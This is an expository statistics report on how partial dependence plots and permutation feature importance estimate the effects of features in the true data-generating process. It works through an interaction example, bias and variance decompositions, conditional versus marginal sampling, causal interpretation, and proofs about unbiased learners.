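# Partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance as estimates of true feature effects

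## What the two methods compute and what they could be estimating

Partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance describe how a predictive model uses its inputs. A partial dependence plot is a curve showing the model's average prediction at each value of one input, with the other inputs varying as they do in the data. Permutation feature importance gives each input a single number, the increase in the model's prediction error after that input's values are shuffled across the rows of the dataset. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed the plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001). In the same year, Leo Breiman proposed the importance measure for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The only thing either method needs from the model is its predictions for given rows, so both work for a neural network as well as for a linear regression.

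Both methods describe a model, but scientists who use them often want to understand the process that produced the data. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process*, list scientific uses of machine learning in which the model is only a means to that end: models of volunteer labour supply, maps of fish biomass, analyses of urban reservoirs, and inferences about behaviour from smartphone use.

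In a linear regression, each coefficient estimates a fixed number in the population, under the regression's assumptions, and has a standard error. A random forest has no such coefficients. An ecologist might see an upward curve in a forest's partial dependence plot and conclude that fish biomass rises with some property of the water. This raises the questions of which real-world curve the plot estimates and how far the plot may be from it.

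### Data, learner and model

Suppose each row of a dataset holds $p$ features $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ and an outcome $Y$. The data-generating process is the unknown joint distribution of features and outcome from which the rows come. The true function is the expected outcome given the features,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x].$$

One reason to choose the mean is that no other function of the features predicts $Y$ with lower average squared error. But $f$ describes only the mean of $Y$. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) construct a case in which one feature affects only the spread of the outcome. A model can then be optimal for squared error without using that feature, even though the feature and the outcome are dependent.

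A learner is a training procedure (say, "grow a random forest with these settings"), and a model $\hat f$ is the prediction function that one run of the learner on one dataset produces. A fresh sample from the same process would give a different model. A second run on the same sample often would too, because many learners use random numbers, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network. Molnar and colleagues therefore treat a model as one draw from a distribution of models, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ below is the average over that distribution. They give the example of a decision tree that never splits on some feature, so the feature has zero importance in that tree. A tree trained on a slightly different sample might well split on it.

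A loss $L(y, \hat y)$ scores a prediction $\hat y$ against the outcome $y$. The rest of this report uses squared error, $(y - \hat y)^2$, unless otherwise stated. A flexible learner fits some of the noise in its training rows, so its loss on those rows underestimates its expected loss on new data. Estimating the expected loss without this bias requires held-out data (rows not used in training).

### Partial dependence

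Write $X_j$ for the feature of interest and $X_{-j}$ for all the others. The partial dependence (PD) of a model on feature $j$ at the value $x$ is

$$PD_{\hat f, j}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\hat f(x, X_{-j})\big].$$

The expectation runs over the distribution of the other features, which nobody knows, so in practice an average over $n$ rows replaces it:

$$\widehat{PD}_{\hat f, j}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}\big).$$

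The partial dependence (PD) at $x$ is the mean of the model's predictions when column $j$ is set to $x$ in every row and the other columns are left unchanged. Repeating this over a grid of values, usually equally spaced points or quantiles of the feature, and joining the points gives the PD plot. Drawing a separate line for each row gives individual conditional expectation curves, and the PD plot is their average.

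How much this average leaves out depends on the model. Friedman recommended it as a useful summary when the shape of the individual lines does not depend too strongly on the other features. If the model is additive, $\hat f(x) = g(x_j) + h(x_{-j})$, every line has the same shape and the PD plot gives $g$ up to a constant. He considered the plot equally useful in the multiplicative case, $g(x_j) \cdot h(x_{-j})$. That is nearly right, but it has an exception that matters for the worked example below.

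Researchers and practitioners differ on which rows to average over. Friedman used the training data, while Molnar and colleagues use held-out data. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) found that common references and software often use the training data without giving a reason. It also found that practitioners on public forums disagree, with some preferring the training data because it is the larger sample and others worrying that the model has overfitted to it.

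### Permutation feature importance

The permutation feature importance (PFI) of feature $j$ is a difference of two expected losses,

$$PFI_{\hat f, j} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, \hat f(X))\big],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is a replacement value that has the same distribution as $X_j$ but no link to the outcome. The estimate takes held-out rows and computes the model's average loss on them. Then it shuffles column $j$, computes the average loss of the same model on the shuffled rows, and subtracts. Because one shuffle is a matter of luck, it is usual to repeat the shuffling several times and average. Nobody retrains the model at any point. Dropping the feature and training again is a different measure, and it depends on two models rather than one.

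Breiman's original procedure was for random forests. Each tree trains on a random resample of the data, which leaves some rows out. As Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) describe it in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, the procedure uses the left-out rows as that tree's held-out data. It shuffles the feature within those rows, records the rise in the tree's error, and averages the rises over all the trees.

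Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any model by permuting the inputs of the model as a whole. Their definition uses two independent draws from the population, $a$ and $b$. Row $b$ keeps its outcome and its other features but takes its value of $X_j$ from row $a$, and the expected loss on such hybrid rows is the "switched" loss. Their estimator averages over all $n(n-1)$ hybrid rows that a sample can supply, whereas Breiman used one random permutation. It is unbiased because it leaves out the pairings that occur in the original data. For large samples they also give a version that needs less computation, which splits the rows into two halves and swaps the feature between them. They report the ratio of switched to original loss, so 2 means a doubled error and 1 means no reliance on the feature, and they note that most of their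 results also hold for the difference. Gregorutti et al., Ewald et al. and Molnar et al. use the difference, as do the formulas here.

The outcome $Y$ appears in the formula for PFI and nowhere in the formula for PD. PD averages predictions, whatever their quality; PFI compares predictions with outcomes. For a linear model with independent features, the formula that Fisher and colleagues derive reduces to

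$$PFI_{\hat f, j} = 2\, b_j \operatorname{Cov}(Y, X_j),$$

with $b_j$ the model's coefficient on the feature. Suppose that by bad luck a training sample gives a pure noise feature a coefficient of 0.5. The PD plot then has a slope of 0.5, which is a correct description of the model. The PFI is zero, because the feature has no covariance with the outcome.

Both methods replace values of $X_j$, and the replacements can be sampled marginally or conditionally. Marginal sampling, which a plain shuffle and the PD formula above both use, breaks the link between $X_j$ and the other features. Conditional sampling preserves it. Conditional PFI draws $\tilde X_j$ from the distribution of $X_j$ given the row's other features, and conditional PD averages over the other features among rows where $X_j$ actually equals $x$, which makes it $\mathbb{E}[\hat f(X) \mid X_j = x]$. The two kinds of sampling suit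 different questions. Fisher and colleagues imagine a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, which tend to rise together; conditional importance measures what wealth adds once age is known. Marginal sampling can also produce absurd rows, such as Molnar and colleagues' example of a person who is two metres tall and weighs four kilograms. Friedman considered conditional averaging for PD but preferred marginal averaging, because the conditional curve mixes a feature's own contribution with those of the features that accompany it. The two kinds of sampling are equivalent if the features are independent.

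### Applying the formulas to the true function

So far the formulas take a model as input. Nothing in them requires that. Molnar and colleagues put the true function $f$ in the model's place:

$$PD_{f,j}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big], \qquad PFI_{f,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

They call these DGP-PD and DGP-PFI, after the data-generating process, or "true PD" and "true PFI" for short. Each definition is simple, but it supplies an estimand, a fixed quantity that an estimator is meant to recover. With an estimand, we can define the bias of a PD plot, or a confidence interval that covers the true value 95% of the time. In a simulation, the researcher has chosen $f$ and can therefore compute the true values and measure the errors directly.

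Gregorutti and colleagues defined permutation importance on the true regression function in 2013 and credited the formalisation to still earlier work. They distinguished this population quantity from its empirical counterpart, which depends on the algorithm, and noted that nobody had yet proved that Breiman's estimate converges to the population quantity. Lead authors Molnar, Freiesleben and König therefore slightly overstate the novelty of their paper for PFI when they present it, in the version published in 2023, as the first work to treat PD and PFI as estimators of ground-truth properties. Their paper does add the same treatment for PD, replaces the random forest with a generic learner, and describes how much the estimates vary from one training run to the next.

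Under squared error the true PFI takes a form that is easier to read. The loss of $f$ on an ordinary row consists entirely of noise. On a row with a replaced value it consists of the same noise plus the squared distance that the replacement moved $f$, and the subtraction removes the noise:

$$PFI_{f,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(X_j, X_{-j}) - f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)^2\big].$$

True PFI is thus the average squared change in the expected outcome when a random replacement takes the place of the feature's own value.

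### A worked example

Take three independent features, each standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and let

$$Y = 2X_1 + 3X_2X_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero, independent of the features. The true function is $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$.

The true PD of $X_1$ at $x$ is the average of $f$ over the other features with $X_1$ fixed at $x$. The product $X_2X_3$ has mean zero, so $PD_{f,1}(x) = 2x$, a line with slope 2. With $X_2$ fixed at $x$, the term $2X_1$ averages to zero and $3xX_3$ averages to $3x \cdot 0 = 0$, so $PD_{f,2}(x) = 0$ for every $x$. The plot for $X_2$ is therefore flat, and by symmetry so is the plot for $X_3$.

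For the true PFI, use the squared-change formula. Two independent standard normal values differ by an amount with mean square 2, which gives

$$PFI_{f,1} = \mathbb{E}\big[(2X_1 - 2\tilde X_1)^2\big] = 4 \cdot 2 = 8,$$
$$PFI_{f,2} = \mathbb{E}\big[9X_3^2\,(X_2 - \tilde X_2)^2\big] = 9 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 18,$$

and 18 again for $X_3$. The value for $X_1$ agrees with a result of Gregorutti and colleagues: the permutation importance of a feature that enters additively is twice the variance of its term, here $2\operatorname{Var}(2X_1) = 8$. None of these numbers depends on the amount of noise. Ratios do. With noise variance 1 the ratio of switched to original loss is 9 for $X_1$ and 19 for $X_2$, while with noise variance 4 it is 3 and 5.5.

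So $X_2$ has more than twice the importance of $X_1$ but a flat PD plot, and both results are exactly true of the process. The individual curves for $X_2$ have slope 3 in rows with $x_3 = 1$ and slope $-3$ in rows with $x_3 = -1$. PD averages these curves, so the slopes cancel, while PFI squares the changes before averaging them, so they add up. This is also the exception to Friedman's multiplicative case, because PD recovers a factor $g(x_j)$ only up to multiplication by the mean of the other factor, which is zero here.

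Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme version. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two fair coin flips and let $Y$ be 1 exactly when they differ. Each coin alone is independent of $Y$, and the true PD of either is flat at one half. But shuffling either coin makes a perfect predictor wrong half the time, so the true PFI is one half under squared error and infinite under the logarithmic loss that Ewald and colleagues use. A positive PFI therefore does not show that the feature alone carries information about the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove that it does if the feature is independent of the other features given the outcome.

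The disagreement can go only one way, at least between true values. For independent features and squared error, a short application of Jensen's inequality gives

$$PFI_{f,j} \;\ge\; 2 \operatorname{Var}\big(PD_{f,j}(X_j)\big),$$

with equality when the feature enters additively. In the example both sides are 8 for $X_1$, while for $X_2$ the left side is 18 and the right side 0. A flat plot with a large importance is what one should see when a feature acts through interactions that cancel on average. The reverse pattern, a clearly sloping plot with an importance of zero, is impossible for the true function under these conditions. If estimates show it, something has gone wrong in the estimation, as with the noise feature and its accidental coefficient of 0.5.

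### Three targets and the errors between them

A value computed from one model on one set of rows could be an estimate of three different things. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish them for importance measures in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for feature importance, and the same distinction applies to PD.

One possible target is the PD or PFI of a fixed model, called its model-PD or model-PFI. An auditor needs this to report how a lender's deployed scoring model uses income. The audit covers only that model, so it doesn't matter that another training run would have produced a different one.

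Another quantity the methods could be estimating is the learner-PD or learner-PFI, $\mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f,j}(x)]$ or $\mathbb{E}_F[PFI_{\hat f,j}]$, which is the average PD or PFI over the models that a learner produces from samples of a given size. For example, it describes how much random forests trained on a thousand rows tend to rely on a feature, rather than how much one particular forest does. Estimating it usually requires refits, which are new models that the same learner trains on fresh or resampled data.

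The ecologist with the fish wants the true PD and the true PFI, which can't be computed directly because $f$ is unknown. Burk and colleagues advise approximating $f$ with a strong learner, chosen by searching over many model types and settings, and they remark that in practice this comes very close to estimating learner importance. That seems right, and it means that the calculation hardly changes, but treating the result as an estimate for the data-generating process requires assuming that the learner's models are correct on average.

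The distance from truth to estimate splits accordingly. For PD at a point $x$,

$$\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}(x) - PD_f(x) = \underbrace{\widehat{PD}_{\hat f}(x) - PD_{\hat f}(x)}_{\text{Monte Carlo error}} + \underbrace{PD_{\hat f}(x) - \mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)]}_{\text{from learner variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_F[PD_{\hat f}(x)] - PD_f(x)}_{\text{bias}},$$

and the same identity holds with PFI in place of PD. The worked example can supply each kind of error.

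Monte Carlo error comes from averaging over finitely many rows or shuffles, and it occurs even when $f$ is known. With 100 rows, the slope of the computed PD line for $X_2$ is 3 times the sample mean of $X_3$, so it is typically about 0.3 above or below zero. The choice of rows changes the height of the line for $X_1$ but not its slope, which is always 2.

Learner variance is the variation between models that the same learner fits to different samples. Averaging predictions over more rows does not reduce it. Molnar and colleagues warn that a large evaluation set nearly eliminates the Monte Carlo error, and the resulting narrow band around a curve can make readers too confident in the curve, which still describes only one model.

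Learner bias is the gap between the average model and $f$. Suppose the learner is ordinary linear regression on $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ with no product term. Averaged over training samples, its coefficients are 2, 0 and 0. Its average PD curves therefore equal the true ones for all three features, even though the learner cannot represent the interaction at all. Its importance for $X_1$ is also right on average, at 8. But $X_2$ has no covariance with $Y$, so by the formula for linear models every model this learner can produce has a PFI of exactly 0 for $X_2$, where the truth is 18. More data would not help, and neither would more refits. One missing term leaves every PD plot correct on average and wipes out the two largest importances. (A learner with no bias at all is a separate matter, and there too the guarantees for PD and for PFI differ.)

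### Where the true values do not exist

The expected outcome at $x$ is meaningful only where rows with features $x$ can occur. Marginal sampling can require evaluating $f$ at other points, and Molnar and colleagues note that the true PD and the true PFI may then be undefined.

An example from Ewald and colleagues, who use it to make a different point, shows how bad this can get. Let $Y$ and $X_1$ be independent standard normal variables and let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$. Every row that can occur has $x_1 = x_2$ and an expected outcome of 0. The constant function 0 and the function $x_1 - x_2$ both fit this description, and we could not tell from any amount of data which of them is $f$, because they differ only on rows that never occur. Yet under marginal sampling, the constant function gives $X_1$ a PFI of 0 and a flat PD plot, while $x_1 - x_2$ gives it a PFI of 2 and a PD plot with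 slope 1. The true marginal values therefore do not exist here. Conditional sampling avoids the problem because a replacement for $X_1$ must then equal $x_2$, so both functions give an importance of 0.

In the worked example, the features are independent and normal, so every combination of values has positive density and all the true values exist. When features are strongly correlated, the true values may still exist even though the data contain hardly any rows in the regions they depend on.

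### Causal readings

Neither estimand is causal as it stands. The true PD averages an expected outcome among people who have certain features, which may differ from the outcome if someone changed a feature.

The gap between the two readings is well documented for PD. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie point out that Friedman's formula is identical to Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference for the average outcome under an intervention. The adjustment is valid only under certain conditions on the data, chiefly that the other features account for everything that influences both the feature of interest and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients and the dataset doesn't record severity, the drug's true PD can suggest harm even when the drug helps. Estimating the PD more accurately would not fix this, because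 the PD is the wrong estimand for the causal question.

When a feature influences other features, its PD plot leaves out the effects it has through them. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a PD plot shows a natural direct effect on the model's output, which is the effect of changing one feature while all the others keep the values they already had. If exercise lowers blood pressure partly by lowering weight, and weight is among the features, the PD plot for exercise omits the reduction that comes from weight loss. A public health office that wants the total effect of an exercise programme would need a different plot.

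For PFI, Fisher and colleagues worked out the causal content for a binary treatment $T$ with other features $C$. They assume that treatment is as good as random given $C$, and that patients with any value of $C$ have some chance of receiving it and some chance of not receiving it. Their result for the ratio, rewritten for the difference, is

$$PFI_{f,T} = \operatorname{Var}(T) \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \Big\{ \big(\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(CATE(C) \mid T = t\big) \Big\},$$

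where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are a patient's outcomes with and without treatment and $CATE(C)$ is the average treatment effect among patients with features $C$. The importance thus mixes the squared average effect with the variation of the effect between subgroups, and it carries no sign. Take a treatment that a coin flip assigns, which raises the outcome by 1 in half of the patients and lowers it by 1 in the other half, where $C$ identifies the two groups. Its average effect is zero and its PD plot is flat, but its true PFI is 0.5. The factor $\operatorname{Var}(T)$ also makes the importance depend on how common the treatment is. As the share of treated patients approaches everyone, the true PFI of the treatment falls towards zero, however well it works.

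## Proofs about bias: when a learner that is right on average gives the right answer

A learner is unbiased at a point $x$ if the models it produces from different training samples average out to the true function there:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)] = f(x).$$

Any one of those models may still be far off. Ordinary least squares is unbiased when the true function is linear in the features, because its coefficients are then right on average over training samples. Molnar and colleagues asked whether the PD and the PFI of an unbiased learner's models are also right on average. The PD is, but for the PFI it depends on the loss and on how the replacement values are sampled. The proofs below assume squared error until the last part. Except where stated, they also assume that models are evaluated on held-out rows, which are independent of the model.

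### Partial dependence

PD is an average over the other features, and the learner-PD adds a second average, over models. The proof exchanges the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[PD_{\hat f,j}(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_F\,\mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\hat f(x, X_{-j})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\,\mathbb{E}_F\big[\hat f(x, X_{-j})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big] = PD_{f,j}(x).$$

The second equality follows from Fubini's theorem, which allows swapping the order of the averages when the predictions are not so extreme that the double average diverges. Molnar and colleagues ensure this by assuming bounded predictions. The third equality holds because the learner is unbiased.

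The same argument works for conditional PD, but the learner only has to be unbiased at feature combinations that occur. Marginal PD also evaluates the model at combinations that are rare or absent in the data, so the learner has to be unbiased at those too.

Heiß and colleagues make the exchange without assuming an unbiased learner. Write $\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_F[\hat f(x)] - f(x)$ for the learner's bias at $x$. Then

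$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[PD_{\hat f,j}(x)\big] - PD_{f,j}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[\Delta(x, X_{-j})\big].$$

PD can be right on average under a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. The learner can be badly biased in every row, as long as those biases cancel when averaged over the other features. If the bias $\Delta$ is the same everywhere, the PD curve shifts up or down but keeps its shape.

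### Conditional importance as a covariance

PFI involves squared predictions, and the average of a square is not the square of the average, so exchanging expectations is not enough. But under conditional sampling, the squared predictions cancel.

Let $\tilde X = (\tilde X_j, X_{-j})$ be a row after the replacement. Conditional sampling gives $\tilde X$ the same distribution as $X$, and makes $\tilde X_j$ independent of $Y$ given the other features. Expanding both squared errors gives

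$$PFI_{\hat f,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^2 - 2Y\hat f(\tilde X) + \hat f(\tilde X)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y^2 - 2Y\hat f(X) + \hat f(X)^2\big].$$

The $Y^2$ terms cancel, and so do the squared predictions, because $\tilde X$ and $X$ have the same distribution. What remains is $2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\hat f(X)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Y\hat f(\tilde X)]$. In the first term we can replace $Y$ by its mean given the whole row, which is $f(X)$. In the second, $Y$ and $\hat f(\tilde X)$ are independent once $X_{-j}$ is fixed, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, and the mean of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$ equals the mean of $f(X)$ given $X_{-j}$. The mean of a product minus the product of the means is a covariance, so

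$$PFI_{\hat f,j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X), \hat f(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\big].$$

This measures how much the model's predictions move together with the true function when we hold the other features fixed and let $X_j$ vary as it naturally does.

The model enters this formula once and unsquared. Averaging over models therefore just puts $\mathbb{E}_F[\hat f]$ in the place of $\hat f$. If the learner is unbiased, the result is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j})]$, which is the true conditional PFI. Molnar and colleagues prove the same theorem by splitting the expected loss into noise, squared bias and variance. The covariance formula is somewhat stronger, since it holds for each individual model. Subtracting it from the true value gives their theorem on the gap between the two:

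$$PFI_{f,j} - PFI_{\hat f,j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_{-j}) - \operatorname{Cov}(f(X), \hat f(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

Their theorem allows a model's PFI to exceed the true value, although they write that intuitively it should tend to be too low, because a model can't use more information about the outcome than the data-generating process contains. Even an ordinary model can have too high a PFI. In the worked example from the previous section, $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2x_3$ with independent features, suppose one training run gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 2.4 instead of 2. The PFI of $X_1$ is then 9.6 instead of the true 8. An unbiased learner must produce some models like this to balance the ones whose PFI is too low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a model's PFI can exceed the true value only if its predictions vary more with $X_j$ than $f$ does. The true PFI is never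 negative, but a model that gets the sign of an effect wrong has a negative PFI.

The formula gives exactly zero for an irrelevant feature. If $f$ doesn't change with $X_j$ once the other features are fixed, its conditional covariance with any function is zero, however badly the model overfits. Ewald and colleagues state a version of this for any loss, in which a non-zero conditional importance implies that the feature and the outcome are dependent given the other features.

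These results assume that the replacement values come from the conditional distribution, which in practice has to be estimated. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, estimate it by predicting $X_j$ from the other features with a random forest, shuffling the prediction errors across rows, and adding them back to the predictions. If the forest predicts $X_j$ poorly, the new rows do not have the distribution of the old ones and the cancellation above fails. However, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that the method correctly identifies irrelevant features if either the model or the sampler is valid. A valid sampler is enough because of the covariance formula, and a valid model is enough because it ignores irrelevant features, so replacing their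 values does not change its predictions.

An estimate of conditional PFI can also be unbiased without measuring the quantity one wants. If two standard normal features have correlation 0.9 and the first has a true coefficient of 1, the first feature's true marginal PFI is 2, but its true conditional PFI is $2(1 - 0.9^2) = 0.38$. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) calls such low values underestimation, and notes that conditional importance has the same target as dropping the feature and refitting the model. Under squared error, the two differ by a factor of 2. I would call 0.38 a correct answer to the narrow question of how much the feature adds when the other is already available.

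### Marginal importance with dependent features

A plain shuffle changes the joint distribution of the features when they are dependent, so the squared predictions no longer cancel. Suppose the learner is unbiased everywhere that shuffled rows can fall. At any such row, the squared error averaged over models is the squared error of $f$ plus the variance of the models' predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y - \hat f(\tilde X))^2\big] = (Y - f(\tilde X))^2 + \operatorname{Var}_F[\hat f(\tilde X)].$$

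The same holds on real rows. Averaging over rows and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[PFI_{\hat f,j}\big] - PFI_{f,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_F[\hat f(\tilde X)]\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_F[\hat f(X)]\big].$$

The 2021 preprint by Molnar and colleagues contains this result as a corollary. The bias is the learner variance averaged over the shuffled data, minus the same variance averaged over the real data. It is zero when the features are independent. When they are dependent, shuffling moves rows to regions with little training data, where models usually disagree more, which makes the PFI too high.

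Least squares with two features shows how large this gets. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation $r$, let the true function be linear, and let the noise variance be $s^2$. With $n$ training rows, each estimated coefficient has a variance of about $v = s^2 / (n(1 - r^2))$, and the two have a covariance of about $-rv$. The covariance is negative for positive $r$ because a sample that gives one feature too much credit tends to give the other too little. Leaving out the intercept, which contributes equally on real and shuffled rows, the variance of the prediction at $(x_1, x_2)$ is

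$$v\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 2r\,x_1x_2).$$

On real rows $x_1x_2$ averages $r$, so the mean variance is $2v(1 - r^2) = 2s^2/n$. On shuffled rows $x_1x_2$ averages zero, and the mean variance is $2v$. The difference is the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[PFI_{\hat f,j}\big] - PFI_{f,j} \approx \frac{2s^2r^2}{n(1 - r^2)}.$$

For $r = 0.9$, $n = 100$ and $s^2 = 1$, the mean variance is 0.020 on real rows and 0.105 on shuffled rows, so the bias is about 0.085. This estimate is slightly low because the calculation treats the covariances in the training sample as equal to the true ones. With normal features and a fitted intercept, replacing $n$ with $n - 4$ gives the exact bias, 0.089. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) proves that for $p$ features the average variance of least-squares predictions on new rows is at least $s^2p/n$, the value used here for real rows.

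The true coefficients don't appear in the formula, so the bias is 0.085 even for an irrelevant feature. This equals the true PFI of a feature with a coefficient of 0.21. For a feature with a coefficient of 1, whose true PFI is 2, the error is only about 4%. The bias therefore matters mostly for deciding whether a weak feature is relevant. The bias halves when the training sample doubles. With more than two features, $r^2$ becomes the share of the variance of $X_j$ that a linear regression on the other features explains.

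Chamma and colleagues find the same problem in a single fitted model. They show that, in a linear model, the PFI of an irrelevant feature correlated with others does not go to zero as the number of held-out rows grows. With two features, their limit is $2\,b_1\,r\,(\beta_2 - b_2)$, where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the fitted coefficients and $\beta_2$ is the true coefficient of $X_2$. If the fitted coefficient is 0.2 for the irrelevant $X_1$ and 0.2 too low for $X_2$, then at $r = 0.9$ the PFI of $X_1$ converges to 0.072. Averaging their limit over training samples gives $-2r \cdot (-rv)$, the same bias as above. More held-out rows make things worse in one respect, because they shrink the error bar around a value that should be zero.

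In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a feature $X_1$ and its near-perfect copy $X_2$ are both irrelevant to the outcome. Their linear model with pairwise interactions, trained on 7,000 rows, still included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. On real rows the two parts almost cancel, and the model explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data. Shuffling $X_1$ separates it from its copy, and this term alone adds about $2 \cdot 0.36^2 = 0.26$ to the loss, so both features appeared relevant under PFI. If the spreads in their setup are standard deviations, as the test error suggests, each of these coefficients has a standard error of about 1.2, so deviations larger than 0.36 would be common.

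Hooker and Mentch (2019) report in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that linear models give accurate importances whatever the correlation. This is compatible with the previous finding because they used 2,000 rows and deliberately little noise (a standard deviation of 0.1). The bias in their setup is therefore on the order of 0.00005, while a feature with a coefficient of 1 has a true PFI of 0.17.

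They also computed importance on the training data, and their theorem for this case shows why PFI should be computed on held-out rows. For a least-squares fit, the average PFI on the training rows is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's sample variance. Squaring a noisy coefficient adds its variance $v$ on average, so the bias is about $2v$, which is 0.105 in the example with $r = 0.9$. Even with independent features the bias is 0.02, whereas on held-out rows it would be zero.

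### Biased learners in the worked example

For a biased learner, the covariance formula gives the error in the average PFI directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_F\big[PFI_{\hat f,j}\big] - PFI_{f,j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(X), \Delta(X) \mid X_{-j}\big)\big].$$

This holds for conditional sampling, and for a plain shuffle when the features are independent, as they are in the worked example. The error in PD is the average of $\Delta$ over the other features, whereas the error in PFI depends on whether $\Delta$ varies together with $f$, so a learner can get one right and the other wrong. The table gives the results for three biased learners, each described by the average of the models it produces.

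| Average model | PD of $X_1$ | PFI of $X_1$ | PD of $X_2$ | PFI of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ (unbiased) | $2x$ | 8 | 0 | 18 |
| $0.8f$ (shrunken) | $1.6x$ | 6.4 | 0 | 14.4 |
| $2x_1$ (no interaction) | $2x$ | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| $f + x_1^2 - 1$ (false curvature) | $2x + x^2 - 1$ | 8 | 0 | 18 |

Shrinking every prediction by a factor of 0.8 reduces both the PD slope and the PFI by 20%. With noise variance $s^2$, the shrunken model's loss is $0.52 + s^2$ on real rows and $6.92 + s^2$ on shuffled ones, so its PFI is 6.4. PFI falls by the factor rather than its square because it compares predictions with outcomes. The mean squared change in the predictions when $X_1$ is shuffled does fall by the square, to 5.12. All importances shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of the features stays the same.

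Feature selection can have the same effect less visibly. If a learner drops $X_1$ in one out of five training runs and is otherwise exactly right, each model has either a slope of 2 and a PFI of 8, or a flat line and a PFI of 0. The learner-PD has a slope of 1.6 and the learner-PFI is 6.4, values that none of the models has.

The covariance formula extends the previous section's result for linear regression without the interaction to every additive model $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + g_3(x_3)$, however flexible its curves. With $X_1$ and $X_3$ fixed, the covariance between $f$ and the model is $3X_3\operatorname{Cov}(X_2, g_2(X_2))$, which averages to zero because $X_3$ does. The PFI of $X_2$ is therefore 0 for any $g_2$. The PD of $X_2$ is right if $g_2$ is flat on average over training runs. The learner's bias is $-3x_2x_3$, which is large in most rows but averages to zero over $X_3$.

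In the last row of the table, the PD curve is wrong but the PFI is correct. The added term $x_1^2 - 1$ has no covariance with $2x_1$, because the distribution of $X_1$ is symmetric, so the PFI of $X_1$ is still exactly 8. The PD curve, however, now falls until $x = -1$ and rises after that. Someone reading the plot would report a turning point that doesn't exist, and couldn't detect the error from the PFI.

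### Are real learners unbiased?

Most learners are not right on average, often by design. Molnar and colleagues list the choice of model class, regularisation, feature selection and too little training data as sources of bias. Regularisation means penalising complicated or extreme models during training. The lasso, for example, is a linear regression that penalises the size of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. The penalty adds some bias in order to reduce variance and improve predictions.

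Tuning a learner for accuracy likewise accepts bias in exchange for lower variance. Suppose an unbiased learner's predictions in the worked example have an average variance of 3.25, which is then also its expected loss above the noise. Multiplying all its predictions by 0.8 adds a squared bias of $0.04 \cdot 13 = 0.52$ (13 is the variance of $f$) but cuts the variance to $0.64 \cdot 3.25 = 2.08$. The total is 2.60, the lowest that any factor can give. A researcher who picks the most accurate version of this learner would thus pick the one with a slope of 1.6 and a PFI of 6.4.

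More data usually reduces the bias, but it can do so slowly. One simulation by Heiß and colleagues used XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. With tuned settings, the bias of its PD for one feature fell only from about 0.54 with 1,250 rows to 0.42 with 10,000, while a tuned model made of smooth curves and pairwise interactions had a bias of 0.02. The true function was smooth, which suits the second model. The feature also had a correlation of 0.9 with another, so marginal PD relied on regions with hardly any training data.

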